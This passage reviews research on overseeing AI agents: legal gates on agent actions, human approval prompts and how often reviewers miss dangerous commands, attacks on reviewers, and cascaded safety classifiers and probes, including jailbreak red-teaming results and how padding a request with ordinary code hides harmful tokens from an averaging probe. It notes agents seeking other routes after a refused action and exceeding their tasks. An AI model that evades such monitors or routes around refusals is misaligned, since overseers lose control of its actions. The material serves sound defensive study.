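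In the proposal, the gate would also have a component that learns from the responsible person's past decisions. This component could deny an action, escalate it or require another approval, but could never allow anything the mandate denies. If the person always approves a certain kind of payment, the component can propose a new clause, which takes effect only when the person accepts it. Errors in the component would therefore tend to block useful work. Wrongly blocking a payment can break a contract, so the mandate also has to limit how far the component may tighten the rules.

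If too many cases reach the responsible person, the system reduces what the agent may do or calls in a second approver. It records each approval under a name, so if someone approves a bad payment without reading it, an auditor can find out who did. Blycha and colleagues accept that none of these measures makes the responsible person read more carefully.

Rules written in advance work best for cases that recur, such as invoices with a changed account number. They work less well for disputes over who is in charge, because these are rare and the people involved may take care to meet the rules' formal requirements.

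### Evidence for the architecture

Nobody has yet shown that AULA reduces harm. Blycha and colleagues are running supercomputer simulations to compare agents governed by AULA with agents under existing controls, and plan to publish the results separately. They say AULA prevents certain failures "by construction", but they describe these as design claims that still need a formal specification and an account of possible attacks. That account would have to cover an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records, companies that agree on a false version of events, and a dishonest control-plane operator.

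The architecture also works mainly among registered agents. A company can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent but cannot stop it from operating elsewhere. If two registered agents harm someone who has no contract with either company, the victim still has to go to court. The two companies' interlocks normally compare records only after the act, so a disagreement over the rules may surface after the money has moved.

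The closest experimental evidence concerns something simpler, a fixed layer of rules placed around language models that advised on public services. Blycha and colleagues report two studies of this layer from Flinders University in Australia. In the larger one, with about 12,600 scored answers, the layer improved all four models' scores. Rules on citing sources and on which sources counted as authoritative produced between 39% and 97% of the gain. In the other study, the layer narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates among ten models from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9.

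These results support putting the rules outside the model, where an institution can inspect them and keep them when it changes models. But the larger study's recommendations cover only single answers and exclude agents. One government set all the rules, so the layer never had to establish who had authority over whom. In the study of ten models, a version of the layer that presented every source on its approved list as authoritative was more vulnerable to instructions planted in those sources than a model without the layer. Adding an integrity check and another required field in the answer fixed the affected cases. A register of legal authority would be a similar target, since a false entry would carry the register's credibility.

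The architecture is also a commercial product. Most of its designers work for Nooriam, which has filed provisional patent applications covering it, and three of them also work for LexChip, which has filed one for related hardware. The designers recommend that organisations let only registered agents take part in activities that may have legal consequences, which would create demand for such products. Their protocols for the register and for presenting an agent's authority are open, so a government could change suppliers. Even so, an independent test would be more convincing than their own simulation.

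### Building the test into the model

A developer could instead train the agent itself to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes, in Blycha and colleagues' summary, agents that rigorously comply with a broad set of legal requirements and refuse to act illegally for their principals. Because the refusal is trained into the agent, it could still work on a route that bypasses the gate. But it depends on the model's own reasoning and leaves no separate record of which rule the agent applied. Blycha and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, because the interlock would have fewer acts to deny if the agent followed the law.

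Requiring an agent to obey the law solves only part of the problem, because anyone who can change the law can change what the agent will do. A law-following agent would refuse the director from the secret meeting if it knew how he was appointed. But it might well help the government freeze its critics' accounts, since the emergency law allows it.

Developers can also give a model broader values in writing, as Anthropic did in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Blycha and colleagues point out that such a document, like a statute book, doesn't specify whose authority the model carries in a particular job. A model could know every rule about board appointments and not know that the board made an appointment at a Sunday meeting without three of the directors.

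The personal essay *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* raises a different objection by asking who decided on these values, who may revise them, and who answers for them if they turn out badly. If a model refuses a minister's order because of a document that a company wrote, people can reasonably ask what gave the company that authority. The refusal may still be right, just as a bank clerk may be right to refuse an order under rules that no voter approved. But the objection becomes more serious when one company's rules govern the work of many ministries.

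### What a model would need to know

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) brings together several tests of legitimate power from political theory. John Rawls required that citizens be able to understand and accept the reasons for the basic rules under which others govern them. Jürgen Habermas asked whether a law came from discussion among free and equal citizens. Mark Bovens divided accountability into people's ability to see what an institution does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Philip Pettit considered power over people who cannot contest it to be domination, even if the holder never abuses it.

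Rost uses these tests to judge an AI that governs people, but they can also apply to a person who gives an AI orders. Suppose an interior ministry uses an agent to maintain the electoral roll. Six weeks before an election, the minister's office orders it to remove 40,000 names. The names may belong to people who have died or moved away, or the minister may be trying to rig the election. If human officials had to carry out the order, some of them might refuse or alert the press. If an agent does the whole job, a gate may be the only point left where anyone or anything could object.

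| What the model has to establish | Information it needs | How someone could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law allows removals at this time | The electoral law in force and the election date | Supply an outdated version of the law |
| Whether the minister gave the order | A signature and a record of who holds the office | Use a stolen account |
| Whether the minister holds office properly | Election results and any court rulings | Forge a ruling or control the news sources |
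| Whether voters can object | Evidence that the ministry notified them and that appeals work | Set up an appeals form that nobody reads |
| Whether the removals favour one party | The names by district, with past voting results | Split the order into 400 batches of 100 names |

An agent inside the ministry may see only the order and a list of names. It could remove eligible voters because the paperwork looked correct, or refuse a routine correction and leave thousands of dead people on the roll. An opponent of the government might cause such a refusal by planting false reports that the minister had seized office illegally.

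How suspicious the gate should be depends on what each error would cost. Let p be the probability that the order is illegitimate, H the harm if the agent carries out an illegitimate order, and B the loss if it blocks a legitimate one. Blocking is better if

pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + H).

If H is a thousand times B, the gate should block any order with more than about a 0.1% chance of being illegitimate. The model would then need to tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.2% risk, which is far more precision than anyone can expect from a political judgement. If the model estimates the risk of every large removal at 0.2%, the gate will block them all.

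Escalation makes this less of a problem because a short delay usually does much less harm than a refusal. The agent could pause the removals and send the case to an electoral court, which can demand documents and hear from the voters. The case must not go back to the minister's own office, since the person who gave the order would then also decide whether it was legitimate. AgentCity also leaves disputes to people, but its human panel can be corrupt, so someone also has to check that the reviewers are independent.

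### Who should run the gate

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI company decides whether its own system is behaving acceptably. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that this arrangement isn't governance, just as a football team that referees its own match has no referee. His example is OpenAI's plan to allow adult content for users who pass an age check. According to the single press report he relies on, the company went ahead after safety staff objected.

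Blycha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the rule that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. They don't want the companies that build agents to own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs those agents. Under AULA, though, a company can run the control plane for its own agents. The protection comes from signed records, the outside register and the other party's interlock, so it is weakest for acts that involve no other company.

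Sawaf's argument from the meaning of "governance" proves less than he suggests. A provider's own gate, whatever it is called, can stop a forged invoice because the provider gains nothing from the forgery. The provider's judgement is least reliable when a stricter verdict would cost it money or delay a product. This is a reason to have outsiders decide those cases, while the provider could still run routine checks.

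Sawaf proposes a separate judgment layer, connected to the AI system while it runs, whose decisions outside authorities can inspect. The usual objection to outside oversight is that only the provider can see inside its model, and a regulator who depends on the provider's reports learns about harm after it has happened. Sawaf accepts that serious oversight needs deep access but denies that the overseer must belong to the company. Bank supervisors, financial auditors and drug regulators all examine the inside of organisations they don't run.

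Overseers need expertise as well as access. Blycha and colleagues observe that lawyers rarely know what an agent's credentials can establish, and that engineers rarely see contractual disputes or a company's compliance procedures. An outside gate for the electoral roll would need people who understand both electoral law and the agent's software. If only the provider can train them or explain the system to them, they will be less independent than they appear. An outside gate also gives its operator the power to stop a company or a ministry from working by blocking every payment or every removal from the roll.

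Sawaf would pass a framework only if it covers every kind of threat, from bad advice to an AI that acts without anyone's approval. No safety measure, including an outside layer, is likely to meet that standard. It is more useful to ask which decisions each operator knows enough to make and can make without a conflict of interest.

### When overseers cannot follow the system

Even an independent overseer must be able to tell whether the system is doing its job. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity in how the rulers and the ruled think. Parliaments already delegate power to experts, such as central bankers. Most members could not set interest rates, but they can see whether prices have risen, question the governor and change the bank's mandate.

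Rost tests what happens if the expert is a superintelligent AI with limited but binding authority. The assessment covers legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or stop the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. Rost finds structural failures in four of these six areas. Rost thinks better institutions could deal with the failures in scope and resilience. The other two need new political theory, because citizens could not understand the reasons for decisions and would be permanently under a power they could not effectively contest.

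The checks also weaken together, because they all depend on the ability to understand what the system has done. If a parliament can't tell whether the AI's energy policy was good, it can't judge whether the AI deserves a penalty, should be shut down or has exceeded its mandate. With a central bank, by contrast, a failure of one check leaves the others in place.

This argument concerns a hypothetical system that governs people, so it doesn't show that overseers of current agents have lost control. But a milder form of the problem could arise while people remain formally in charge. For example, an agent might draft a 3,000-page tax reform, which an elected minister signs. The permissions are in order, the minister has legal authority, and voters can remove the minister at the next election. If neither the minister nor parliament understands the reform, however, it is unclear in what sense they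 decided on it.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers a partial test of legitimacy. It holds that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. People must be able to judge the authority's record, even if they don't understand its reasoning. This works for tasks with early, visible results, such as supplying electricity. It is harder for a tax reform, whose effects may take ten years to appear. If the agent responsible for the reform also compiles the statistics, its record is no longer independent evidence.

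### The cost of checking legitimacy

Blycha and colleagues don't report a measured compute overhead for the legal interlock. They leave two measurements to a later paper: the delay the interlock adds to each act and the number of acts the wider system can handle.

The cost will depend mostly on how often the gate uses a language model. A semantic evaluator may have to read the mandate, the contract and the relevant law. If these come to 20,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), each reading costs €0.36 at Goujon's assumed price of €18 per million tokens. For 10,000 payments a week, the weekly cost is €3,600, or €180 if coded rules settle 95% of the payments.

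Lawyers' time could cost more than the computing. If every pair of companies needs its own contract, n companies need n(n − 1)/2 contracts, or 4,950 for 100 companies. At two working days each, that is 9,900 days of legal work, so the companies would need standard terms.

In the electoral roll case, most of the work is finding out the facts. A model can read the ministry's files in minutes, but someone may have to contact voters who have used the appeals procedure to learn whether it works.

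## Human approval of individual actions

Most of the designs described so far send their hardest cases to a person. AgentCity uses a human panel, and AULA escalates to a person named in the mandate. Both depend on the reviewer reading the request and stopping it if it is dangerous. Much of the evidence on whether reviewers do this comes from coding agents, which ask a developer for permission before running a command, and developers often fail to do it.

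### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt pauses the agent and shows the reviewer the proposed action. The reviewer can refuse it or allow it once. Some tools, such as Copilot CLI and Codex, also let the reviewer grant a broader permission for the rest of the session or longer.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what approval prompts contain. Some contain only a yes-or-no question about allowing an action, with no context. Most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. The most informative prompts are for file edits, where they show the file before and after the change, and for whole plans, which they describe in ordinary language. Developers therefore get the least information about individual commands, which make up most of what they approve.

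A command often doesn't reveal its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example and identifies user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of the reports the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

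Other commands are dangerous only on some computers. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. One command involved a settings file where many developers keep passwords for online services and others keep nothing secret. Players could not tell which kind this was.

To judge an action, a reviewer needs to see its effect and the task it is meant to serve. The task matters because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than anyone asked, as happened to software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The paper also suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. The clerk's screen would therefore show the two account numbers, the finance manager's original instruction, and a warning that the bank may not be able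 to reverse the payment.

Refusing an action stops only that action. Agents usually look for another way to reach the same goal, so a developer who wants the work to stop has to interrupt the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt more often. They seem to move from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching the work ("on the loop").

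Reviewing the finished code cannot replace either kind of supervision, because the code may show no sign of harm the agent did while writing it, such as deleting a database.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

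Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

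With so many testers, chance could move the overall result by only about two percentage points either way. The set-up is a bigger source of doubt. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than developers working on their own projects. They also knew less about the files than a project's owner would. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, which would make the result too favourable to human review.

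The decline over a session is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so comparing early and late prompts also means comparing different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the change, and it doesn't give a false-block rate for the testers.

Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made automatic approval the default for many customers. The numbers may still be right, but a test by an outside group on developers' own projects would be more convincing.

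Anthropic examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. The comparison is limited because a model graded the harm and because users chose their own settings. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

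### Whether fewer questions lead to better answers

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may review better when the agent asks rarely and about something large, but these rates alone don't establish that.

The two figures don't establish this. If 98% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them, so a high approval rate is compatible with careful review. Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires commands known to be dangerous, like those in Anthropic's experiment. A developer may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the proposed design. The 39% suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

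Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested part of the idea on 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and seven that were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

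The first group approved every action. The second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had not already allowed, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote four standing rules, on spending, sending, deleting and private data. Each rule allowed that kind of action, required the agent to ask, or prohibited it.

| Design | Prompts per person | Total time | Overreach blocked |
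|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions first | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules | 39.6% |

The second group spent 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for the first, but blocked no more of the overreach. The third group did worst, mainly because its members avoided deciding in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. People in all three groups still reported a lot of control, so a reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence that a gate works.

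The experiment also has weaknesses. Yan added people to the third group later without random assignment, and the three designs differed in more than the number of prompts. Participants took about 11 minutes in total, which is too short to show what happens after hundreds of requests. Fewer prompts may still prevent the decline that Anthropic saw in long sessions. But Yan found no evidence that fewer prompts make people better at judging the ones that remain, and neither experiment tested plans. Testing them would require hiding a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many reviewers find it.

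The miss rate was 86% for Anthropic's testers, 40% for Yan's first group and about a third for players of scalex.dev's game, which people had played 40,000 times. The players were looking for threats, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were overreach, described in plain language. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closest to the situation of most people who approve an agent's actions.

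### Why reviewers miss things

Approval fatigue can explain only part of the misses. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands.

Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system without examining its output critically, even when other information contradicts it. SAIG's guide to human oversight distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clerk pays a forged invoice because the agent recommended it. In an error of omission, the clerk overlooks a forged invoice because the agent didn't flag it. Unlike fatigue, this bias can affect a reviewer's first decision.

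An agent's work encourages the bias because it often looks complete and plausible even when it is flawed, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out. People also find it harder to stay engaged after a run of successes. In an earlier study that *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites, developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes accepted it because it had passed its tests.

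The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Such accounts can't show how often this happens, but they do show that people may approve actions because they are rushed, so a company shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as proof that its staff trust the agent.

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, use four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. For the clerk who reviews payments, they are:

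- **Knowledge.** The clerk understands what the agent does and what will happen if the payment goes out or stays on hold.
- **Power to intervene.** The clerk can stop the payment, and the agent cannot send it by another route.
- **Self-control.** Nobody is threatening the clerk, who is also not too tired to think.
- **Suitable motives.** The clerk wants to prevent fraud and doesn't just want to empty the queue.

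Time affects several of these conditions. Gaube and colleagues say an organisation must provide time, resources and clear responsibilities. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to prevent it. A clerk who has eight seconds per payment and answers for every loss is in that position. The company can blame the clerk for missing a fraud, even though its own schedule made the fraud hard to catch.

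### Attacks on the reviewers

A person who can release payments is an obvious target for anyone who wants one released. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analyse human oversight as if it were a computer system that someone might attack.

The most direct danger is a stolen login. An attacker who tricks the clerk into revealing a password can approve payments in the clerk's name, and the records will show a normal human approval. An attacker can also bribe or threaten the clerk into approving the payments, which leaves the same records.

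An attacker can also deceive an honest reviewer by changing what appears on the screen. If the approval prompt shows the genuine account number while the agent submits a forged one, even a careful reviewer will approve the payment. The software should therefore build the prompt from the exact call that will go to the bank, rather than from the agent's description of it.

An attacker who overloads the system that reviewers use, or their network connection, prevents them from intervening at all. If a company's payments wait for approval, the attack only delays them, but if payments go out unless a reviewer vetoes them, they go out with no effective review.

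Ditz and colleagues recommend monitoring for intruders and other standard security measures. It also makes sense to store the logs where neither the agent nor the reviewer can change them, since either could otherwise hide a forbidden action. The analysis is theoretical and includes no estimate of how common such attacks are, but it shows that adding a reviewer creates new accounts, screens and connections that someone has to protect.

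### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each making 20 tool calls an hour. A gate sends 10% of the calls to a person, and each review takes two minutes.

50 × 20 × 10% = 100 reviews an hour

100 × 2 minutes = 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours of review for every hour of work

Four reviewers could just keep up if they spent 83% of their time on reviews, but requests would sometimes have to wait. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes before a reviewer opens a request. Each agent sends two calls an hour to a person, so it would spend about eight minutes of every hour waiting for the queue and the review. A fifth reviewer would cut the average wait in the queue to about 24 seconds and each agent's total waiting time to just under five minutes an hour.

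If the agents run day and night, keeping four desks occupied takes 17 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness.

Each of the four reviewers sees 25 requests an hour and so has seen 50 after two hours. By their 50th request, Anthropic's testers were stopping only about 5% of dangerous commands. If 1% of requests are dangerous, the team sees eight dangerous ones in an eight-hour day and, at the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, would stop about one. Trained staff with two minutes per case should do better, but the company would have to measure this.

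The company could save most of the labour by letting reviewers decide faster. At eight seconds per prompt, the pace of Yan's first group, one reviewer could handle all 100 requests in 13 minutes. But that group missed 40% of the overreach, even with plain-language descriptions.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

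- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, these duties largely overlap with the four conditions that Ditz and colleagues use.

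The most specific rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers biometric identification. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that two people should verify a match before an organisation acts on it. The Act allows some exceptions, including in policing and border control. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, and it sets no maximum miss rate.

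These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the manufacturer in the invoice example would have to set its own standard.

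### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to request approval less often. If the gate sends 1% of calls to a person instead of 10%, the 50 agents produce ten requests an hour, and one reviewer can handle them in 20 minutes. The effectiveness of the oversight then depends on how the gate selects that 1%.

Users who decide for themselves which actions need approval often choose badly. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. Too many prompts can thus leave a company with no human review, though a correctly configured sandbox still limits the damage.

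Reviewing plans saves less time than it might seem. If each of the 50 agents submits a plan every four hours and each plan takes ten minutes to read carefully, the company needs about two hours of review for every hour the agents work. A plan helps the reviewer judge whether the agent has understood the task, which is hard to tell from a single command. But a plan omits details such as the forged account number, so plan review works best alongside a gate that stops the agent when it departs from the plan or reaches an irreversible step.

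A second reviewer doubles the labour and helps only if the first is reasonably good. If two reviewers each miss 86% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, 75% of those commands will get past both. If each misses 40%, as reviewers in Yan's first group did, 16% will get past both.

The true joint miss rate would be higher because almost everyone misses some cases. In that group, 88% of participants approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post about the trip. Calculating each of the seven actions separately gives a joint miss rate of 20%. It would rise further if each reviewer relied on the other to be careful, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example. Letting either reviewer block an action would also increase false blocks, from the first group's rate of about 6% of necessary actions to about 11%. Such a rule makes sense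 for large, irreversible payments but not for routine commands.

The company can use planted test cases to check whether its reviewers are paying attention, which it cannot learn from any of these remedies. It occasionally shows a reviewer a dangerous request that cannot run, as Anthropic did once per session, and records the decision. Airports use the same method when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags.

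In the staffing example, a reviewer handles about 1,000 requests in a 40-hour week. Ten planted cases a week would add 20 minutes. After a month, a reviewer who had missed 8 of 40 would have a measured miss rate of 20%, but the true rate could be from about 10% to 35%. Combining results from the whole team would give a reliable figure much sooner.

Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert by making dangerous requests seem less rare, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases if they all look alike, and the cases cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Managers can still use them to set working hours. If a team starts to miss more planted cases after 50 requests, its manager can give reviewers a break or other work at that point.

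## Automatic checks that pass only doubtful cases upward

Sending 1% of agents' calls to human reviewers instead of 10% cuts the reviewers' work to a tenth, but the dangerous calls have to be among that 1%. Automatic checks often select these calls in a cascade, where each check examines only what the previous one flagged. AI companies use cascades to screen users' requests and models' answers, and more recently to review agents' actions.

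### What a cascade costs

Suppose the first check costs c₁ per case and the second costs c₂. Every case goes through the first check, which flags a share f of them for the second. The expected cost per case is

C = c₁ + f × c₂.

Let f be the fraction of cases the first check flags, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs per case of the first and second checks. The cascade costs less than running the second check on every case when f is below 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first check costs a tenth as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as the first check flags fewer than 90% of cases.

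In the accounts department example, 20 of the 10,000 actions each week are dangerous. Checking an action costs 0.2 cents with a small model and 7 cents with a larger model that reads the agent's history. The small model flags 19 of the 20 dangerous actions and 10% of the harmless ones, or 1,017 in all. If the larger model checks only those, the expected cost is 0.2 + 0.1017 × 7 = 0.91 cents per action, or €91 a week. Running the larger model on every action would cost €700 a week.

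Misses and false blocks combine in different ways. Let m₁ be the first stage's miss rate and m₂ the second stage's miss rate on the dangerous cases that reach it. Let a be the share of harmless cases that the first stage flags, and b the share of those that the second stage then blocks. For the whole cascade,

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

false-block rate = a × b.

If the larger model misses 10% of the dangerous actions it receives and blocks 5% of the harmless ones, the cascade misses 14.5% of dangerous actions, or about three a week. It blocks 0.5% of harmless actions, or about 50. If the small model blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 998 harmless actions.

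The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms, because each one leads to a 7-cent review instead of a late payment. It must miss few dangerous actions, because the second stage never receives the cases that the first one lets through. If the company makes the small model more sensitive, so that it flags 20% of harmless actions and misses only 1% of dangerous ones, the extra reviews cost about €70 a week and the cascade stops about 0.7 more dangerous actions in that time. That is roughly €100 for each one, which is worth paying to stop a forged invoice for €18,400.

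If the second stage is a person, the same 998 extra cases would take 33 hours at two minutes each, and approval fatigue would raise the reviewer's miss rate. This is a good reason to put a more thorough model between the first check and the person.

### Two classifiers for requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a list of plain-language rules they call a constitution, which is separate from the document of values that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of sample conversations, both permitted and forbidden, and the team uses these to train the classifiers,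 which are also language models.

One classifier reads the user's request. A second rescores the answer after every token the model writes and stops it as soon as the score exceeds a threshold. This lets the user start reading before the answer is complete.

Sharma and colleagues tested the system on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give answers it would normally refuse. The system refused more than 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate for real requests by 0.38 percentage points.

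The paper's best-known robustness result comes from an earlier prototype that refused far more harmless requests. People offered a reward for defeating its safeguards spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field. The paper therefore doesn't show that a single system had both low overhead and resistance to human attackers.

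### Reading the answer together with the question

A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that is clear only from the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then judges the answer in light of it while the model is writing.

Red-teamers found 2 serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for a rebuilt version of the older design, which is less than half the rate. But the exchange classifier used 50% more computing because a larger model monitored every answer.

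The team then built a cascade. Its first stage was a classifier about a third as expensive as the second, and it flagged roughly 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the formula gives

C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of the total, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. A newer model and more efficient software had already cut the second-stage classifier's computing by a factor of three. The cascade therefore contributed a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives with these rounded figures. The first stage now used most of the computing, so any large further saving had to come from there.

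### What a linear probe computes

As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. It needs them to choose the next word, so they cost nothing extra. A linear probe multiplies each activation x by a fixed weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

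If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and the constant is −2, then z is −0.9 and p is 29%. A real probe does the same calculation with many thousands of activations. Training finds weights that give harmful exchanges a high p and harmless ones a low p.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, would need about eight billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

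The training labels mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe must score every token. If a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same polite paragraph, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. Both changes improved the results.

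On about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming, the probe almost matched the larger of the two separate classifiers. More usefully, its errors overlapped less with that classifier's errors than the two classifiers' errors overlapped with each other. This is the independence that layered defences need. For exchanges that the probe flags, the final system combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

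The probe works only on the activations of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model it wants to guard.

### How the overhead fell to about 1%

The final system runs the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the formula gives C = 0.055. The earlier cascade's value of 0.43 is 7.9 times as high, which is consistent with the paper's reported factor of about 8.

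| System | Computing (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The widely quoted 40-fold reduction in compute compares the last system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a compute overhead of roughly 1% if the system guards Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%. The same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage overhead to a smaller guarded model.

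The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, beginning on 1 December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system records its verdicts without enforcing them. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third compared with the rebuilt version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. One discovery is consistent with a true rate of up to 28 per million attempts, so the test can't establish that this system is more robust than the others in the table. It does show that the large reduction in computing didn't cause an obvious collapse in protection.

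### Google's probes and very long requests

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Their cascade has two thresholds. It allows a request if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and has a language model decide the cases in between. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks anything on its own.

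The simplest probe averages its scores over every token in the request, which fails when the request is long. If someone puts 100 harmful tokens into 900,000 tokens of ordinary program code, the harmful tokens contribute about 0.01% of the average. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long requests. A probe that acts on the single highest score instead tends to raise false alarms, because one of so many tokens will probably score high by chance. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless requests.

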